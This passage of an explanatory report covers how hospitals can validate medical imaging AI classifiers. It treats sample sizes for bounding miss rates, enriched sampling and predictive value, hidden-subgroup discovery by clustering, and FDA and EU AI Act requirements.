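| Prevalence | Any assumed mix of diagnoses, by reweighting cases | The actual mix at the new hospital |
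| Annotation | A labelling rule that someone has written down | How local doctors label borderline images |

If a classifier fails in simulation, that can be a good reason to reject or repair it before labelling any local images, but a simulation tests only the alterations that someone thought to include, so passing doesn't rule out failures under others.

### Counting diseased patients

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of diseased patients. If the patients are independent, the chance of no misses among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

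(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 2%, a hospital needs about 150 diseased patients and no misses. Four mammograms of one woman count as one patient. If the disease affects 1% of patients, 150 cases correspond to about 15,000 unselected patients. To be 95% sure of finding at least 150 cases, the hospital would need about 17,000.

The same claim about a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients needs about 150,000 images if the disease is equally common there, and more if the subgroup has fewer cases.

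A single miss also raises the requirement:

| Misses | Diseased patients needed for a 2% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 237 |
| 2 | 315 |
| 3 | 388 |

The hospital should choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding patients until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A test that allows no misses in 150 patients is also hard to pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

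Many medical classifiers miss far more than 2% of diseased patients, and a hospital may first want to check for a large drop in sensitivity, which takes far fewer cases. Suppose the developers report a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital tests 20 diseased patients and raises an alarm if the classifier detects 15 or fewer. If sensitivity is still 90%, a false alarm occurs 4% of the time. If it has fallen to 60%, the test raises an alarm 95% of the time. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 diseased patients.

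### Enriched samples

A hospital can avoid labelling 15,000 new images by using enriched sampling, which deliberately includes more diseased patients than random sampling would. For example, it could select 150 patients with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 300 without cancer from its records. The artificial ratio does not bias sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups.

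The positive predictive value does depend on the ratio. If the classifier detects 135 of the 150 cancers and wrongly flags 15 of the 300 healthy patients, 90% of its positive results in the sample are correct. With a sensitivity of Se, a specificity of Sp and a true prevalence of π, the value in practice is

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

At a prevalence of 1%, the predictive value is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. With only 300 healthy patients, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. That range alone puts the predictive value between 10% and 23%.

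Reweighting corrects the ratio of sick to healthy patients but not biased selection within either group. For example, if hospitals often missed small early cancers, a sample drawn from their records will contain too few of them, and the estimated sensitivity will probably be too high. Later scans and cancer registries can help find some of the missed cases.

Checking only the images that the classifier flags reveals no missed cancers, and checking a small sample of the others gives only a loose limit on how many it missed. Suppose the classifier flags 900 of 15,000 images, 135 of them correctly, and doctors check a random tenth of the other 14,100. If they find no cancer among those 1,410, the 95% upper bound on the cancer rate in the unflagged images is about 3/1,410, or 30 cancers in all 14,100. The classifier could then be missing as many as 30 of 165 cancers, or 18%.

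*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) lists repeatability and reproducibility alongside accuracy. A hospital can test the first two without establishing a diagnosis, by imaging some patients twice or on two machines.

### Groups that nobody recorded

A classifier can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients, such as the patients with collapsed lungs but no drains. If nobody has recorded what defines the group, auditors can search for it by clustering the images, which is called subgroup discovery.

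In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), using 223,228 chest X-rays. They described each image by its features from CLIP, a network not trained specifically on medical images, and by the classifier's predicted probabilities. They fitted 15 clusters to one set of images without using diagnoses, then assigned 22,281 other images to those clusters and used labels to measure performance in each.

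Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with about 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and other findings. Some of the more striking clusters were:

| Main characteristics | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Pacemakers, positive predictions | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
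| Men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the method finds gaps that ordinary subgroup analysis misses. The size of these gaps is misleading, however, because the clusters depend partly on the classifier's predictions. The worst cluster consists almost entirely of images with positive predictions, so its accuracy is close to the share of positive predictions that are correct. The reported figures imply that this share is about 58% across the whole test set, so the cluster's 61% accuracy is roughly what any collection of positive predictions would show.

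Moving many of the detected cases into that cluster also lowers sensitivity in the others. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending men with a high body mass index for manual assessment, because the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in their cluster. But when patients were grouped by recorded information, sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for morbidly obese patients, about the same as for everyone. A hospital should check sensitivity in men with a high body mass index directly before changing their care. Clustering on the image features alone would also give a fairer comparison.

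The pacemaker cluster is a more useful lead, since pacemakers are visible objects that a classifier could use as a shortcut. When the team retrained the classifier to do better on this cluster, balanced accuracy on images with pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had these labels, which is probably too few to establish a gain this small.

Clusters from a medical version of CLIP showed gaps of similar size but were more often related to lung disease. Features learned outside medicine can therefore help to decide which images to examine, but they cannot replace the labels. In an artificial test, the method also separated images to which a hospital tag, a line, both or neither had been added.

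*Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that discovered groups may have no clear clinical meaning. Two of the cardiomegaly clusters had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 points in sensitivity. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), a forerunner of the cardiomegaly study, reports a group of 738 images on which accuracy was 5%. All but 17 of the images were negative, so nearly all the errors were false positives. A doctor would have to look at such images to find out what they have in common.

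Confirming that every cluster is safe takes many more labels than finding a suspicious cluster. The smallest cardiomegaly cluster had 223 images. If 15% of them showed an enlarged heart, that would be about 33 cases, and even if the classifier detected all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9%. To show with 95% confidence overall that the miss rate is at most 2% in all 15 clusters, an auditor would need about 285 diseased patients in each, or nearly 4,300 in total, and the classifier would have to detect every case.

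### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the evidence it wants from manufacturers in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for fiscal 2027. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

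In the draft, the FDA recommends that validation data sufficiently represent the device's intended patients. Test data should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from completely different clinical sites. The FDA also wants a list of compatible imaging devices and protocols, and performance estimates with confidence intervals. It generally considers it appropriate to report results separately by patient characteristics, geographic site and equipment. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release.

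Past practice has often fallen short of this. RAPS (2025), a regulatory society's news service, describes a study that found clinical performance studies for only 505 AI devices (55.9%) at the time of FDA clearance. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found reporting on age subgroups for fewer than 19% of approved devices.

In the EU, medical AI falls under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The device rules already require clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires data that are sufficiently representative and take account of the geographical setting where a high-risk system will operate. Other articles cover robustness, human oversight and monitoring after release.

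The AI Act's main high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's summary gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI embedded in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The requirements may also change before then, because the European Commission can now limit them where product law already contains similar ones, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. Kuhn and Buettner's 2025 statement that the AI Act and FDA guidance "now mandate" systematic auditing was therefore premature for the EU. It was also too strong for the FDA guidance, which was a draft.

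Neither the FDA nor the EU appears to accept feature analyses or OOD scores in place of clinical performance data. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to explain any extra metrics or visualisations that add context to a device's output. These could include feature analyses and OOD scores, but only in addition to the performance results.

A device can satisfy all these recommendations without anyone having tested it at a particular hospital. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, plans to work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in use and is looking for US hospitals to help develop an evaluation framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised buyers to agree on how to notice failures and who has the authority to switch a device off.
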